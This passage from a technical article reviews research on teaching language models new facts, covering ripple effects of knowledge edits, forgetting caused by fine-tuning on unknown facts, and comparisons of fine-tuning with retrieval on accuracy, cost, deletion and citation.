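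The limit of 20 tokens per answer probably matters a great deal, because it left the models little room for reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts. These models recalled each fact perfectly but could only guess when a question required two of them. When they wrote out the intermediate step, their accuracy on new questions was good. The Odile Marsh question may be easier than these, because a model already knows Azerbaijan's capital, whereas both facts in each of the paper's questions came from fine-tuning.

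Researchers are still trying to make an edit update related facts without the model having to write out its reasoning. For example, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to find the other facts that should change. For now, a developer can add the new fact's likely consequences to the training text or let the model reason before it answers.

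### Effects on other answers

RippleEdits also tested whether an edit preserved other facts about the same subject, such as who Prince's mother was. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly before. ROME had appeared to do much less damage on CounterFact, but CounterFact tests facts about similar subjects. In RippleEdits, the model must recall all the facts about one subject through the same edited output.

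Ordinary training on new facts can do wider damage. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size, varying how many of the answers the model already knew. They fitted this formula for test accuracy, in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If the model has learned the whole set, the predicted accuracy is 44.2% when all the facts are known and 36.4% when half are unknown.

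The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the harm came late in training. When all the training facts were unknown, the model's accuracy on other facts it had known well before was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early mostly avoids the damage by leaving the new facts unlearned, so it is little use for adding them.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B after training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The last column gives accuracy on known facts outside the training set.

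| Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training set | none | 95.8% |

LoRA didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on other known facts stayed between 78% and 84% across several LoRA ranks and with other methods that limit changes to the weights.

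Self-distillation worked better. The researchers trained the model on known questions for one pass and saved a frozen copy. As the model learned the new facts, they penalized it when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts and kept 91% accuracy on the others.

The experiments also suggest why forgetting happens. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places, some with realistic names and others with random identifiers. Learning that a place called "Bergadena" was in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random identifiers, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting, so limited capacity can't be the main cause. A new fact seems to interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly. A test of the Odile Marsh fact should therefore include questions about other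 coaches and people with similar names.

A model can also give newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which learning a new fact made its answer more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This could explain why Llama answered "Alençon" to thousands of questions after Pletenev and colleagues trained it on ten facts.

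The Neural Knowledge Bank and sparse memory fine-tuning both caused less forgetting than training all the weights, but their tests did not focus on similar names.

### Added weights against retrieved text

Early comparisons strongly favoured retrieval. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after their training data ended. Mistral-7B scored 48.1% without help, 50.4% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text and 58.8% after training on ten paraphrases of it. It scored 87.5% with retrieval alone and 83.0% with both retrieval and paraphrase training. The other two models also did best with retrieval alone.

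*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests Mistral-7B on questions that require combining several pieces of information about events in 2024. The model scored 27.6% on its own, 32.0% after training on the articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on questions and answers.

Neither training result fairly measures how well training can add facts to a model's weights. Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in attention, and Kaplan and colleagues found that training attention alone added almost no facts. The training and test questions came from the same short passages, so the model trained on questions may have seen near-duplicates of the test questions. That model also used a classifier trained to choose among the answer options, which the retrieval system lacked.

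Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent comparison in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They used larger models to generate questions with explained answers and many rewritten versions of the source documents, then trained two 8-billion-parameter models on this material. They compared the trained models with the original models, which used retrieval, on questions about stories (QuALITY), patient records (LongHealth) and company reports (FinanceBench).

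| Test and model | Trained weights | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth, Llama 3.1 | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth, Qwen3 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench, Llama 3.1 | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench, Qwen3 | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Combining trained weights with retrieval scored highest in every comparison. Trained weights alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six, but most of the leads are small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so a lead of 4.6 points there is about seven questions.

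Some of the combination's advantage probably comes from practice at answering questions, since the retrieval system's model had no such training. Han and colleagues found that training on questions about patient records helped a model learn from rewritten stories. A retrieval system whose model had practised answering questions about unrelated documents would be a fairer comparison. Han and colleagues also trained the models' own weights, so a small adapter might not do as well.

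Retrieval can also fail because the collection doesn't contain what the question needs. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for medicine did significantly better on exam questions than a general model with retrieval from textbook-style material. Retrieval didn't significantly help either model. The fine-tuning data and the retrieval collection contained different knowledge, so this doesn't directly test whether it is better to put a fact in the model's weights or in the collection.

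#### Costs, deletion and citations

To prepare their largest training set, Han and colleagues generated 700 million tokens, over 400 times the length of the original stories. They estimate that generating the set and training on it would take 18.5 hours on one H100 GPU. This assumes the GPU always runs at its theoretical peak speed, so a real run would take longer.

Once the facts are in the weights, the prompt doesn't have to include them. This saves a lot of money compared with putting the whole collection in every prompt, but much less compared with retrieval. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.57 per question with 7,000 facts in the prompt and $0.002 with one retrieved fact. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) puts the search itself at under $0.0001. Both papers promote a retrieval system called Knowledge Objects, but retrieving one fact would be much cheaper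 with other systems too, because the model has far less text to process.

Separate adapters take up much more storage than text. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), an adapter for one entity took 10.4 MiB, while the entity's triples took 188 bytes. Loading the right adapter also takes time, so the paper claims only that adapters shorten the prompt.

| | Facts trained into shared weights | One adapter per document | Retrieved text |
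|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work per question | None | Finding and loading adapters | Searching and reading passages |
| Preparation | Generating text and training | Training or generating each adapter | Indexing the documents |
| Deleting a fact | Retraining, with no guarantee of removal | Removing or rebuilding the adapter | Deleting or correcting the passage |
| Citing a source | Not directly | The document, but not an exact passage | The exact passage |

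Neither removing an adapter nor deleting a passage erases a fact that the base model already knows.

Retrieval is better when facts change often, when users need citations or when they ask few questions about each document. If Odile Marsh resigns, someone can correct one line of text instead of retraining the model and checking all four kinds of question again. Training makes more sense for a stable collection that users ask many questions about, especially if search often misses relevant passages or the prompt has little room for them.

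Combining training with retrieval can give the best accuracy if the training is thorough. Ovadia and colleagues used ten paraphrases and got worse results than with retrieval alone, while Han and colleagues used far more varied text and got better ones. The models and tests also differed, so the amount of training text may not be the only reason for the different results. Han and colleagues mixed general web text into the training to limit forgetting, but left a fuller study of it to later work.
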